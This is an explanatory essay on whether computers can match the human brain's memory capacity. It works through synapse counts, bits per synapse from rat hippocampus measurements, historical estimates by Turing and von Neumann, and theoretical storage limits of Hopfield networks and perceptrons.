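# Whether Computers Can Already Match the Human Brain's Capacity to Store and Learn

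## What is being compared, and in what units

People have compared the storage capacity of the human brain with that of computers since the first electronic computers appeared. Estimates of the brain's capacity range from about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) to more than 10^15 bits (125 terabytes). A common estimate, given by the research group AI Impacts in *Information storage in the brain*, is 10 to 100 terabytes. A few large hard disks can hold 100 terabytes, and would cost $3,000 at the price of $30 per terabyte that the group used in *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015).

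Computers caught up with the brain in storage years ago, but researchers still dispute whether any machine can learn as a person does, from as little experience and over as long a time. Part of the dispute comes from ignorance about the brain, but a good part comes from people using words such as "capacity" and "memory" for different quantities.

### Synapses, parameters and bits

Nerve cells, or neurons, send one another brief electrical pulses. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. Its strength (how much a pulse on one side affects the cell on the other) can change with learning, and most estimates of brain capacity assume that memory resides largely in these strengths. De Cheveigné (2025), in *Graceful forgetting*, gives rough counts of 10^11 (100 billion) neurons and 10^14 (100 trillion) synapses. He also lists other places where the brain might keep information,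 including the growth and rewiring of synapses, the branches of neurons, supporting cells called astrocytes, and DNA or RNA. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, found synapse counts between 10^13 and 10^15. The usual reference count is 10^14, with 10^15 as a high one.

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind present AI systems, loosely imitates this arrangement. It consists of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Training adjusts numbers called parameters or weights, most of which set how strongly one unit affects another, so people often compare parameters with synapses one for one. The comparison is convenient but uneven, because an engineer knows exactly how many bits each parameter occupies, commonly 8 or 16, whereas a neuroscientist has to infer what a synapse holds from its size or behaviour.

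The bit comes from information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) observed that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. Two relays have four possible states, three have eight, and N have 2^N. Each new relay doubles the number of states but should add the same amount of storage as the one before it, so storage is measured by the logarithm of the number of states. A device with n distinguishable states holds log2(n) bits, where log2(n) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. Two devices with n and m states have n × m joint states, and log2(n × m) = log2(n) + log2(m), so their capacities add.

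The number of states need not be a power of two. Shannon's example is the digit wheel of a desk calculator, which has ten positions and so holds log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Turing (1950) described a wheel with three positions, which holds about 1.6 bits. A byte has 256 states and holds eight bits. The same calculation applies to living tissue if the number of states is known. According to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, researchers there could tell apart about 26 sizes of synapse, and log2(26) is about 4.7 bits, a little more than half a byte.

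This rule has two conditions. First, two settings count as different states only if the rest of the system can reliably distinguish them. This matters for synapses because a synapse can have any size within its range, just as a dimmer switch can be set to any angle. Second, capacities add only when the devices can change independently. Ten switches fixed to one rod, so that they all go up or down together, hold one bit rather than ten. AI Impacts lists among the weaknesses of its own figure that synapses do not appear to be entirely independent and that some do not appear to store information at all.

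The estimate also depends on which features of the brain are recorded. In *the brain and the web*, Dix counted the bits needed to record every connection and its strength. He assumed 10^10 neurons, so identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes 34 bits (log2 of 10^10 is 33.2, rounded up), and he allowed 6 more for the strength. Forty bits for each of 10^14 synapses make 4 × 10^15 bits (500 terabytes), 85% of which record where the connections lead. How much of that 85% to count depends on how far one thinks the brain learns by rewiring connections rather than by adjusting their strengths.

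Confusing bits with bytes changes an estimate by a factor of eight, even when the biology is agreed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, estimated that 10^15 bits of hard disk would cost about $50,000, based on a 2017 price of $0.05 per "Gb". That figure is correct only if "Gb" means gigabit. Disk prices normally refer to gigabytes, and AI Impacts' figure of $30 per terabyte is $0.03 per gigabyte, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy seem to have mixed up the units. At $0.05 per gigabyte, 10^15 bits would cost $6,250. The apparent error doesn't weaken their argument, since they wanted an upper limit.

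### Capacity, content and speed

Storage capacity is the most information a system could hold, and stored content is the information it actually holds and can use. Turing supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "lots of blank sheets", and elsewhere in the same paper he calculated how much a stack of paper can hold. A hundred sheets of 50 lines, with room for 30 digits on each line, hold 150,000 decimal digits, or about 500,000 bits (62 kilobytes). A notebook of that size has the same capacity whether it is blank or full. Its content starts at nothing, and can stay very small even when the notebook is full, if the owner has written the same telephone number on every line.

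For brains, the gap between raw capacity and usable content may be enormous. Landauer (1986) used memory experiments instead of cell counts to estimate that a person holds about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of usable content, a hundred-thousandth of what 10^14 synapses would hold at one bit each. Merkle considered the smaller figure the better guide, arguing that the brain is highly redundant and that having so many synapses does not prove they all add to memory. He concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people already had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. His conclusion depends mostly on that condition, because Landauer's figure measures how much a person ends up remembering, and a system may need a great deal of spare capacity to learn that much.

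Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a computer can move between its memory and its processor, is another separate quantity. Suppose a household disk holds 20 terabytes and a computer can read 250 megabytes a second from it. Reading the whole disk then takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. This doesn't matter to someone who wants one photograph, but a program that had to read the entire disk before producing each word of a reply would be too slow to be useful. A neural network is more like that program than the photograph search, because it uses a large number of its parameters at every step.

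### Four readings of "already feasible"

Anyone who asks whether computers can already match the brain's capacity to store and learn may have one of four things in mind.

*Storage feasibility* means that one can buy enough digital storage to match the brain's capacity. On AI Impacts' figures, this has been true for about a decade, and only a very high estimate of the brain's capacity would change that. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives a capacity of around one petabyte (10^15 bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits), based on the Salk work. Even that much storage would cost $30,000 at $30 a terabyte.

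*Speed feasibility* means that a machine can read the bits fast enough to think with them. In older estimates, this costs far more than storage. AI Impacts put storage at $0.007 to $0.07 an hour, with the cost of the disks spread over five years, and the hardware and electricity to match a brain's computation at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Those prices are years out of date, and what the brain computes is poorly understood. Still, even the closest pair of figures differs by a factor of more than 60,000, so the low price of storage is poor evidence that the computation is cheap too.

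*Learning feasibility* means that a machine can learn as much as a person from the same experience. Disk space and bandwidth cannot establish this, because a computer with 125 terabytes of empty storage has the capacity but has learned nothing. Learning feasibility depends on how much text, visual input or practice the machine needs to fill that storage with something useful, and on whether it can keep learning during use without losing what it learned before.

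*Economic feasibility* means that all of this can be done at a price someone would pay. That price depends on the buyer and the purpose. A government may pay a price for one research machine that no company would pay to process its invoices.

A yes or no answer to one reading of the question does not carry over to the others. For example, a machine with far less storage than a brain might still do a particular job as well as a person. Turing's estimate was for such a machine.

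### The first estimates: Turing and von Neumann

Turing put human memory at "about ten thousand million binary digits", or 10^10 bits (1.25 gigabytes), in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk on the ACE, a computer then being designed. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online history chapter, quotes this alongside his figure for the ACE's main store, about 200,000 binary digits.

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing's 1950 paper, proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine out of sight and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, or bits (1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes), but did not say whose estimates they were. He favored the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction of the capacity was used for the higher kinds of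 thinking and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) to play the game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". By comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. The Manchester computer then held about 165,000 bits, roughly 1/6,000 of the 10^9 he thought might be enough for the game.

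The 10^9 is therefore a guess at how much a machine would have to store for one task, not an estimate of the brain's capacity. Turing clearly thought somebody would have to supply that content. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. With no days off, they would produce about 1.1 × 10^9 digits. He found this too slow and proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it instead. In present terms, he had moved from storage feasibility to learning feasibility.

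Turing was not very worried about speed. He said a machine needs enough storage and speed, but that the machine parts corresponding to nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than the cells. This compares one component with one cell, and doesn't explain how a machine with few components could keep up with billions of cells working at once.

Later writers have sometimes confused Turing's numbers. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite 10^7 bits as an amount that Turing thought practical for passing the test, but his sentence was about the size of store that engineers could build in 1950. They also describe his range for the brain as still generally accepted. That may be so, but the range is easy to accept because it spans five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000).

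The mathematician John von Neumann reached a far larger number later in the 1950s. He supposed that a nerve cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second and counted each as one bit. If all 10^10 cells receive impressions at this rate, the total input is 1.4 × 10^11 bits a second. Over a life of sixty years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds, that comes to 2.8 × 10^20 bits (35 exabytes, or 35 million terabytes). He presented this as the memory a nervous system would need, assuming it never truly erases anything. Merkle, who describes the figure as a count of all the neural impulses in a lifetime, considers it almost certainly too high.

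The multiplication measures traffic. A telephone line in use for sixty years carries a vast number of words and stores none of them. Traffic would equal storage only if every impulse brought something new and the brain kept all of it. The first condition does not hold in this calculation, because most nerve cells receive their input from other nerve cells, so a sum over all cells counts the same event again at every cell that passes it on.

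Memory researchers disagree sharply about whether the brain discards what it receives, according to de Cheveigné, because a person who cannot recall something may have lost access to the memory trace rather than the trace itself. He thinks memory has a fixed size and the brain keeps summarising old material to make room for new, much as someone with a diary limited to 1,000 words would have to rewrite it every day. If so, the total information received can grow throughout life without any increase in storage. Von Neumann's total seems too large to be a measure of what synapses hold. Spread over 10^14 synapses, it comes to 2.8 million bits each, whereas the Salk Institute reports 4.7. A brain that kept everything would need another store besides its synapses, and de Cheveigné does not rule one out.

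The table lists the main figures by kind of evidence. The entry for 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each is just the reference count multiplied by the Salk figure.

| Kind of evidence | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory experiments (Landauer) | about 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| Guess for the imitation game (Turing) | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| Range reported in 1950 (Turing) | 10^10 to 10^15 | 1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes |
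| Common synapse-based range (AI Impacts) | 8 × 10^13 to 8 × 10^14 | 10 to 100 terabytes |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes |
| Full record of the wiring (Dix) | 4 × 10^15 | 500 terabytes |
| High synapse-based total (Scientific American) | 8 × 10^15 | 1 petabyte |
| Lifetime nerve traffic (von Neumann) | 2.8 × 10^20 | 35 exabytes |

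## Anatomical estimates: counting synapses and their distinguishable strengths

Most estimates of the brain's capacity between 10^13 and 10^16 bits come from multiplying the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. If each of N independent synapses has n distinguishable strengths, together they can hold N × log2(n) bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity*, a theoretical paper on memory in networks of neurons, treats such figures as upper bounds. An ideal observer inspecting every synapse directly would recover all of that information, but a brain has to read its synapses through the firing of its cells.

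An error in the synapse count usually changes the capacity estimate more than an error in the number of distinguishable strengths. A tenfold error in the count changes the estimate tenfold, while the same error in the number of strengths changes it by only 3.3 bits per synapse.

### Counting the synapses

The brain has too many synapses to count individually, so one method is to count those in a small block of tissue under an electron microscope and scale up by volume. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories of facts. The block contained 449 synapses, or about 2.5 per cubic micrometre. At that density, 10^14 synapses would fill 40 cubic centimetres and 10^15 would fill 400.

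A human brain is roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres, so either count would fit. But much of that volume is long-distance wiring, cell bodies and blood vessels, where synapses are scarce, and synapse density elsewhere varies by region and species. The result depends on which blocks of tissue researchers sample and how much of the brain they take those blocks to represent.

The other method multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each. A 2012 magazine article by Forrest Wickman, quoted by AI Impacts, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 10^14. AI Impacts puts the count at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. With 100 billion neurons, this means 1,800 to 3,200 synapses each, while the high count of 10^15 would require 10,000. These averages are hard to determine precisely, and the tenfold difference between the reference count and the high count carries over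 fully into the storage estimate.

### Measuring the strengths

Before 2015, neuroscientists classed synapses as small, medium or large and thought each could store one or two bits, according to *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), the Salk Institute's press release on the work of Bartol and colleagues. Their paper replaced this rough classification with a measurement.

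A neuron sends signals along a fibre called the axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs that stick out from a dendrite, each with a rounded head and a thin neck. The volume of the head is a good stand-in for the strength of the synapse, because larger heads have a larger contact area and more receptors, and the axon facing them has more packets of chemical transmitter ready for release. Bartol and colleagues built a three-dimensional model of everything in a block of tissue from electron microscope images of successive thin slices. Of the 449 synapses in the block, they excluded 142 that the edge cut through and 20 that lay directly on the shaft of a dendrite, which left 287 complete spines.

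The largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To convert that range into bits, the researchers also needed to know how precisely the brain sets the size of a synapse, because some of the variation might be accidental. The ideal experiment would compare two synapses on one dendrite with exactly the same history of signals. The tissue already contained such pairs, since one axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same incoming pulses and belong to the same receiving cell. If experience sets their size, they should end up equal, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

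The team found ten usable pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. For each pair they calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median was 0.083, and small synapses matched as closely as large ones. The coefficient was 0.39 for 127 pairs in which one axon contacted two different dendrites. Seventeen pairs drawn at random would match as well as the real ones about once in 5,000 tries. Tracing errors don't explain most of the differences, because two people measured every spine in the main block twice and their median error was about 1%.

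To turn this precision into a number of sizes, the researchers used signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. They assumed that synapses with the same history form a bell curve around a typical size, with a standard deviation of 8.3% of that size. They then laid such curves side by side across the whole range, spaced so that neighbouring curves overlap by 31%. An observer who had to assign a synapse to one of two neighbouring curves would be right 69% of the time. This spacing makes each typical size about 17% larger than the one below it, and the number of sizes in a sixtyfold range is

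N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.3

where 1.015 is the value that corresponds to 69% on a bell curve. The base-2 logarithm of 26.3 is 4.7, hence the 4.7 bits.

Sixty-nine per cent is a generous standard for calling two sizes distinguishable, because guessing would be right half the time. But the estimate in bits is not very sensitive to the standard. Bartol and colleagues also tried 76%, which gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. Putting 95% into the same formula gives between 14 and 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits.

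The small number of pairs and the assumption that a shared history made them alike are bigger weaknesses. In eight of the 17 pairs, both synapses were also on the same swelling of the axon, so some of their similarity may come from a common supply of material. The researchers left out one group of three synapses on a single swelling, in which the middle spine was much larger than the two beside it. They say that including the group would not have changed their estimate much. They suggested that the three synapses had competed for the same transmitter packets, which is reasonable but means that something besides the history of signals can set the size of a synapse.

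A further difficulty is that a neuron cannot read a synapse's strength from one pulse. Hippocampal synapses are unreliable, and a pulse often releases no transmitter at all. If a pulse has probability p of causing a release, averaging the results down to a given coefficient of variation (CV) takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

pulses. At p = 0.1 and a CV of 0.083, that is 1,306 pulses, or about 22 minutes at one pulse a second. At p = 0.5 it is 145 pulses, or 2.4 minutes. Bartol and colleagues concluded that synapses must average their activity over minutes to reach the precision seen in the pairs. In the press release, this became a claim that synapses move up or down a size every 2 to 20 minutes. The microscope images were snapshots, however, and the team never watched a synapse change size. If synapses really did change that often, one would have to ask how they keep a memory for years.

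### Later results from the same laboratories

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads from smallest to largest and divided them into bins. The first bin holds the smallest head and every head whose coefficient of variation with it is below the median for the matched pairs. The next head starts a new bin, and so on. This method produced 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4.

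If synapses filled all 24 bins equally, each would carry log2(24), or 4.59 bits. In fact one bin held 36 of the 288 heads and others held far fewer. Shannon's formula for entropy allows for this by weighting each bin by the share p of synapses in it:

H = sum of p × log2(1/p)

This gives 4.1 bits, as much as 17 equally common sizes would carry.

The new method is much less sensitive to extreme values. An older set of images contained one spine head of 0.55 cubic micrometres, larger than any in the block. Adding that single head raises the 2015 method's result by half, to 39 sizes, but adds only one bin to the new method's 24. The revision was worthwhile even though the number of bits hardly changed, because a claim about 10^14 synapses should not depend so heavily on one of them.

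Samavat and colleagues also give a median coefficient of 0.12 for the pairs, compared with 0.083 in the 2015 paper. They used only the ten pairs from the main block, which may account for some of the change. But the ratio between the two numbers is close to the square root of 2, which is also the ratio between the results of the two common formulas for the standard deviation when a sample has two members. Samavat and colleagues say they used the formula suited to small samples, and the 2015 team may well have used the other one. Putting 0.12 into the 2015 paper's formula for the number of sizes reduces the 26 sizes to about 19, and the 4.7 bits to 4.2.

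The method assumes that both synapses in a pair have the same strength, but each bin is only as wide as the median difference within pairs. About half of the pairs therefore differ too much to fit in one bin, and with errors that frequent, a synapse does not reliably store 4.1 bits.

The block came from an area of the hippocampus called CA1, and other parts of the hippocampus gave lower figures. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, studied the neighbouring dentate gyrus in two rats. They stimulated one side of the brain with rapid bursts to produce long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that is a standard laboratory model of learning, and used the other side as a control. Thirty minutes later, the control side had 6.5 distinguishable synapse sizes (2.7 bits) and the stimulated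 side had 12.9 (3.7 bits). Stimulation had increased the numbers of both very small and very large spines, which widened the range.

The control result shows a flaw in the 2015 formula. Pairs with a shared history and pairs chosen at random had the same median coefficient, 0.46, so knowing a synapse's history did not help predict its size. The formula still returned 2.7 bits, although Samavat and colleagues write that synapses would store no information if the brain had no precision in setting their strengths. With only ten control pairs, Bromer and colleagues could easily have missed a real similarity between synapses with a shared history, but the 2.7 bits are not evidence of one.

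The same check applies to CA1. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites had a coefficient of 0.39, and their sizes were no more alike than those of random pairs. Putting 0.39 into the formula gives seven sizes, or 2.8 bits. So of the 4.7 bits reported for CA1, only about 1.9 come from the close match between synapses with the same history. This rough correction suggests that the measured precision supports closer to two bits than five.

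Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, applied the newer method to the dentate gyrus and added animals examined two hours after stimulation. Control synapses had a capacity of 2.0 bits, compared with 3.0 bits for stimulated synapses after 30 minutes and 2.7 bits after two hours. Measured this way, a synapse's capacity varies with recent activity as well as location, unlike a memory chip's. The researchers suggest that dentate synapses match less closely because the cells there are less active and have less shared history to record.

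None of these measurements comes from the human brain, or even from the cortex, the outer layer that contains a large share of human synapses. Bartol and colleagues cite a 2015 reconstruction of mouse cortex in which synapses joining the same axon and dendrite were also similar in size. In mouse visual cortex, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2019) found two broad groups of synapses, small and large, and proposed that learning switches a synapse between two stable states, so each synapse would store one bit. Samavat and colleagues reply that paired synapses were closely related in size within each group too, so one bit is probably too low. They also note that nobody had measured the precision of those pairs. Until someone does so in human tissue, the 4.7-bit estimate describes only one part of the rat hippocampus.

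### From one synapse to the whole brain

The table multiplies several values for bits per synapse by the reference count and the high count.

| Bits per synapse | With 10^14 synapses | With 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (two-state switch) | 10^14 bits (12.5 terabytes) | 10^15 bits (125 terabytes) |
| 2.0 (dentate gyrus, control) | 2 × 10^14 bits (25 terabytes) | 2 × 10^15 bits (250 terabytes) |
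| 4.1 (CA1, entropy of the bins) | 4.1 × 10^14 bits (51 terabytes) | 4.1 × 10^15 bits (513 terabytes) |
| 4.7 (CA1, 2015 method) | 4.7 × 10^14 bits (59 terabytes) | 4.7 × 10^15 bits (588 terabytes) |
| 8 (one byte, assumed) | 8 × 10^14 bits (100 terabytes) | 8 × 10^15 bits (1 petabyte) |

The estimates within each column vary eightfold. Accepting the rodent measurements narrows that range to a factor of about two, which leaves the tenfold gap between the columns as the larger uncertainty.

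Bartol and colleagues give no figure for the whole brain in their paper. The petabyte estimate comes from the press release, in which co-senior author Terrence Sejnowski said that the new measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte". The Salk Institute does not give the synapse count behind this estimate. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte requires 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, more than even the high count, so the estimate reaches a petabyte only with the high count and some rounding up. With 10^14 synapses, the same measurement gives about a seventeenth of a petabyte.

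The tenfold increase is also doubtful. Bartol said in the release that his team had found ten times as many synapse sizes as people had assumed. But capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of sizes. Going from one or two bits to 4.7 multiplies a synapse's capacity by between 2.4 and 4.7.

AI Impacts' range of 10 to 100 terabytes has a weaker source. The group took it from Wickman's article, which says that most computational neuroscientists favour it. Wickman's own calculation assumes that each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, which gives the upper end of the range but doesn't explain the lower end. One byte per synapse would require 256 distinguishable strengths, about ten times as many as Bartol and colleagues found. Their 2015 result, which Sejnowski called a "bombshell", therefore lowers this popular estimate of the brain's capacity from 100 terabytes to 59.

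Using its own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and assuming one byte for each, AI Impacts calculated a capacity of 180 to 320 terabytes. It still kept 10 to 100 terabytes as its best guess, because it could not tell whether the experts behind Wickman's range disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one stores. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the same count gives 106 to 188 terabytes. That is probably a better estimate from the anatomy than the range AI Impacts chose, provided the count is right and CA1 is typical of the brain.

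Another popular figure is 2.5 petabytes, which Wickman's article gives as the highest guess, with one terabyte as the lowest. AI Impacts repeats the 2.5-petabyte figure without a derivation, and it is hard to reconcile with the measurements. It equals 2 × 10^16 bits, or 200 bits for each of 10^14 synapses. Even with 10^15 synapses, each would have to hold 20 bits, or about a million distinguishable strengths. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain would need 4.3 × 10^15 synapses, or 43,000 on each of 100 billion neurons.

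### Do synapses vary independently?

The sizes of the paired synapses that made the 2015 measurement possible are not independent. If both synapses always end up the same size, the pair holds 4.7 bits rather than 9.4. The Salk Institute says such duplicates occur about 10% of the time in the hippocampus, so correcting for them would lower the total only slightly.

Bromer and colleagues found another kind of dependence, in which some synapses grew and others shrank after stimulation while the total synaptic area along each stretch of dendrite stayed about the same. A fixed total by itself reduces capacity only slightly, because if fifty synapses must add up to a set amount, forty-nine can still vary freely. The loss could be far greater if large groups of synapses grow and shrink together because their neurons tend to fire together, but a block containing 449 synapses is too small to show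 whether this happens.

*Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a theoretical paper from 2025, examines Hopfield networks, simple model networks that store patterns in their connections and can recall a whole pattern from part of it. It reports that dependence between synapses can produce synergy rather than redundancy, meaning that several connections together can carry more information about the stored patterns than the sum of what each carries alone. A network therefore shouldn't be judged one synapse at a time. Synergy cannot raise the total above the anatomical ceiling, though, because N synapses with n strengths each have only n^N joint states.

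### Storage outside the measured strengths

The spines in each 2015 pair matched closely in neck diameter as well as head volume, although the two measures were only weakly related. Bartol and colleagues concluded that learning regulates at least two aspects of a spine's shape, which may serve different functions. The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse leaves out any information the neck carries independently, as well as information held in the choice of which neurons to connect.

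A neuron can also change how readily it fires in response to the same input. Bromer and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which stimulation resembling that of learning easily produced such changes in the dentate gyrus. These changes probably store little information compared with synapses, because there are far fewer neurons. One adjustable setting of 4.7 bits for each of 10^11 neurons would hold 4.7 × 10^11 bits (59 gigabytes), a thousandth of the synaptic total. Even a separate setting for each of a hundred branches per neuron would add only 10% to that total.

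The 2015 paper reports that spines touching or next to a branch of an astrocyte, a type of supporting cell, did not differ in size from spines far from any astrocyte. Being close to an astrocyte therefore does not seem to set the strength of a synapse, at least in that block of tissue. A study of spine sizes can't settle whether astrocytes store information of their own.

The storage capacity of molecules is the hardest to bound. Some molecules clearly keep a record of past activity. For example, the enzyme CaMKII adds up calcium signals inside a spine over minutes to hours and helps trigger changes in the spine's size. But the synaptic estimate already includes any record that ends up as a change in spine size, so only a molecular store that lasted independently of synaptic strength would add to the total.

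Such a store could in principle be enormous. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits. If neurons could write memories into their DNA, 10^11 of them would have room for 6 × 10^20 bits (75 exabytes), more than a million times the synaptic figure. This counts only physical room, and a cell might not be able to write to it or read it back in time to be useful. Samavat and colleagues allow that biochemical stores could add to their estimate, but they don't measure how much.

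## Theoretical estimates: how much a network of synapses can usefully hold

A synapse with 26 distinguishable sizes can store up to 4.7 bits, but a brain cannot use all of that capacity. Each memory involves many synapses, and each synapse takes part in many memories, so storing a new memory disturbs synapses that older ones depend on. This interference begins long before the synapses run out of distinguishable states.

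Theorists measure how much usable information a model network holds by comparing the patterns it was given with the patterns it recalls. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* defines stored information as the number of bits that the recalled patterns provide about the originals. Dividing this by the number of synapses gives usable bits per synapse, which can be compared with the bits per parameter measured in language models.

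### Interference in a Hopfield network

The classic calculation is for the network John Hopfield described in 1982. Every neuron connects to every other and has one of two values, +1 (active) or −1 (inactive). A memory is a pattern of these values. Storing it adds one unit to the strength of the connection between two neurons if their values match and subtracts one if they differ. Recall starts with the neurons set to a damaged version of the pattern. Each neuron then switches on or off according to the weighted sum of its inputs, until the values stop changing.

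*Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) gives a limit of about 0.14 random memories per neuron, or 140 memories in a network of 1,000 neurons. When the neurons in such a network are in one of the stored patterns, that memory contributes 1,000 units to each neuron's input, all in the right direction. The other 139 memories contribute random amounts in both directions, with a standard deviation of about √(1,000 × 140), or 374 units. The right input is 2.7 times as large as this noise, so only about 0.4% of neurons take the wrong value. With 500 memories, the noise rises to 707 units and about 8% of neurons take the wrong value. Their errors corrupt the input of all the others, and recall fails.

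At the limit, 140 memories of 1,000 bits each make 140,000 bits. The network has 999,000 connections, counting both directions between each pair of neurons, so it holds 0.14 bits per synapse. This allows for a few mistakes. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) associates the 0.14 with an error threshold of 0.5%. For recall without errors, the paper's formula for N neurons gives N / (2 ln N) memories, or 72 in this example.

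The strength of each connection in the example is the sum of 140 steps up or down. Most of these sums are near zero, and recording one takes about 4.6 bits by Shannon's entropy formula. That is close to the capacity reported for a hippocampal synapse, yet each connection adds only 0.14 bits of recallable memory to the network.

### The limit for a trained unit

Hopfield's rule stores each memory in one step and makes no correction if recall is poor. Elizabeth Gardner (1988) calculated how much the best possible set of connections could hold. Her calculation applies to the perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The unit has to learn a yes or no answer for each pattern in a set of random inputs. Training runs through the patterns repeatedly and adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong answer. If any set of weights gives all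 the right answers, this procedure will find one.

There are 2^P ways to assign yes or no to P patterns. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines the unit's capacity as the largest P for which it can learn at least half of these assignments. For random patterns and N connections, this capacity is 2N. The choice of half matters little in a large unit, because the share of learnable assignments drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around that point. A unit with 1,000 connections can therefore learn about 2,000 random one-bit answers, or 2 bits per synapse. It stores only the answers and could not reproduce the patterns.

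Gardner calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings solve the task. With few patterns to learn, many very different settings work. The fraction shrinks as patterns are added, and at capacity the remaining solutions are practically identical. She assumed that weights can take any value, provided their squares add up to a fixed total. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains how to add a safety margin, so that the unit still answers correctly when its input is slightly damaged. This margin lowers the capacity, so 2 bits per synapse is the limit for a unit without it. A unit can learn more patterns if they are correlated, but each then carries less information because it is partly predictable from the others.

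Each neuron in a Hopfield network is a unit of this kind. Training the neurons one by one could in principle raise the limit from 0.14 patterns per neuron to 2, a fourteenfold gain from better learning alone. But this training requires repeated practice on every pattern, whereas people remember many things that happened only once.

Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, discuss a model that stores far less than its synapses could hold. The model, a later one of Hopfield's, uses 1,000 neurons to store facts about people, with 216 bits for each person. Its nearly one million two-state synapses could hold just under a million bits, enough for about 4,500 people, but recall became noticeably worse at about 250, or roughly 0.05 bits per synapse. Collins and Jin compare this with a design that gives each memory its own neuron. With the same number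 of synapses and 50% more neurons, it stores 500 people. They say this design needs only twice the minimum number of synapses, but by their own count of 216 bits per person it uses about nine times the minimum.

Brains also seem to use sparse patterns, in which only a small fraction of neurons are active. Sparse patterns overlap less, so a network can store many more of them, but each contains less information. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) reports that large networks with a suitable learning rule store on the order of 1 bit per synapse however sparse the patterns are. At exactly 1 bit per synapse, a network of 1,000 neurons could hold 1,000 memories with half the neurons active, or about 23,000 with only five active.

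The table applies these results to the whole brain.

| Theoretical result | Usable bits per synapse | With 10^14 synapses | With 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10^13 bits (1.8 terabytes) | 1.4 × 10^14 bits (18 terabytes) |
| Large networks, dense or sparse patterns (Dubreuil and colleagues) | about 1 | 10^14 bits (12.5 terabytes) | 10^15 bits (125 terabytes) |
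| Single trained unit (Gardner) | 2 | 2 × 10^14 bits (25 terabytes) | 2 × 10^15 bits (250 terabytes) |

### Overwriting and the lifetime of memories

These totals are for networks that stop learning once they are full and whose synapses can usually be as strong as the calculation requires. Brains keep learning, and real synapses are limited in strength. This difference became clear in the early 1990s, when the physicist Daniel Amit led a project to build a memory network in an electronic chip. According to Fusi, new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing. Fusi and Amit traced the problem to the limits on synaptic strength, which the theories of the 1980s had ignored.

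Take a synapse that is either weak or strong, and suppose that each new memory sets it to the strength required with probability q. Once set, the synapse carries no trace of its earlier state. The share of synapses that still record a given memory after t later ones is therefore proportional to

q(1 − q)^t

An ideal observer can detect the memory as long as its trace is stronger than the noise from the other memories. For N independent synapses, the trace starts at about q√N times the noise. With 10^14 synapses and q = 0.5, that is 5 million times the noise, but the trace halves with every new memory and falls to about the noise level after 22 of them. Adding synapses hardly helps, because the number of detectable memories grows only with the logarithm of N, and a thousand times as many synapses would add five memories.

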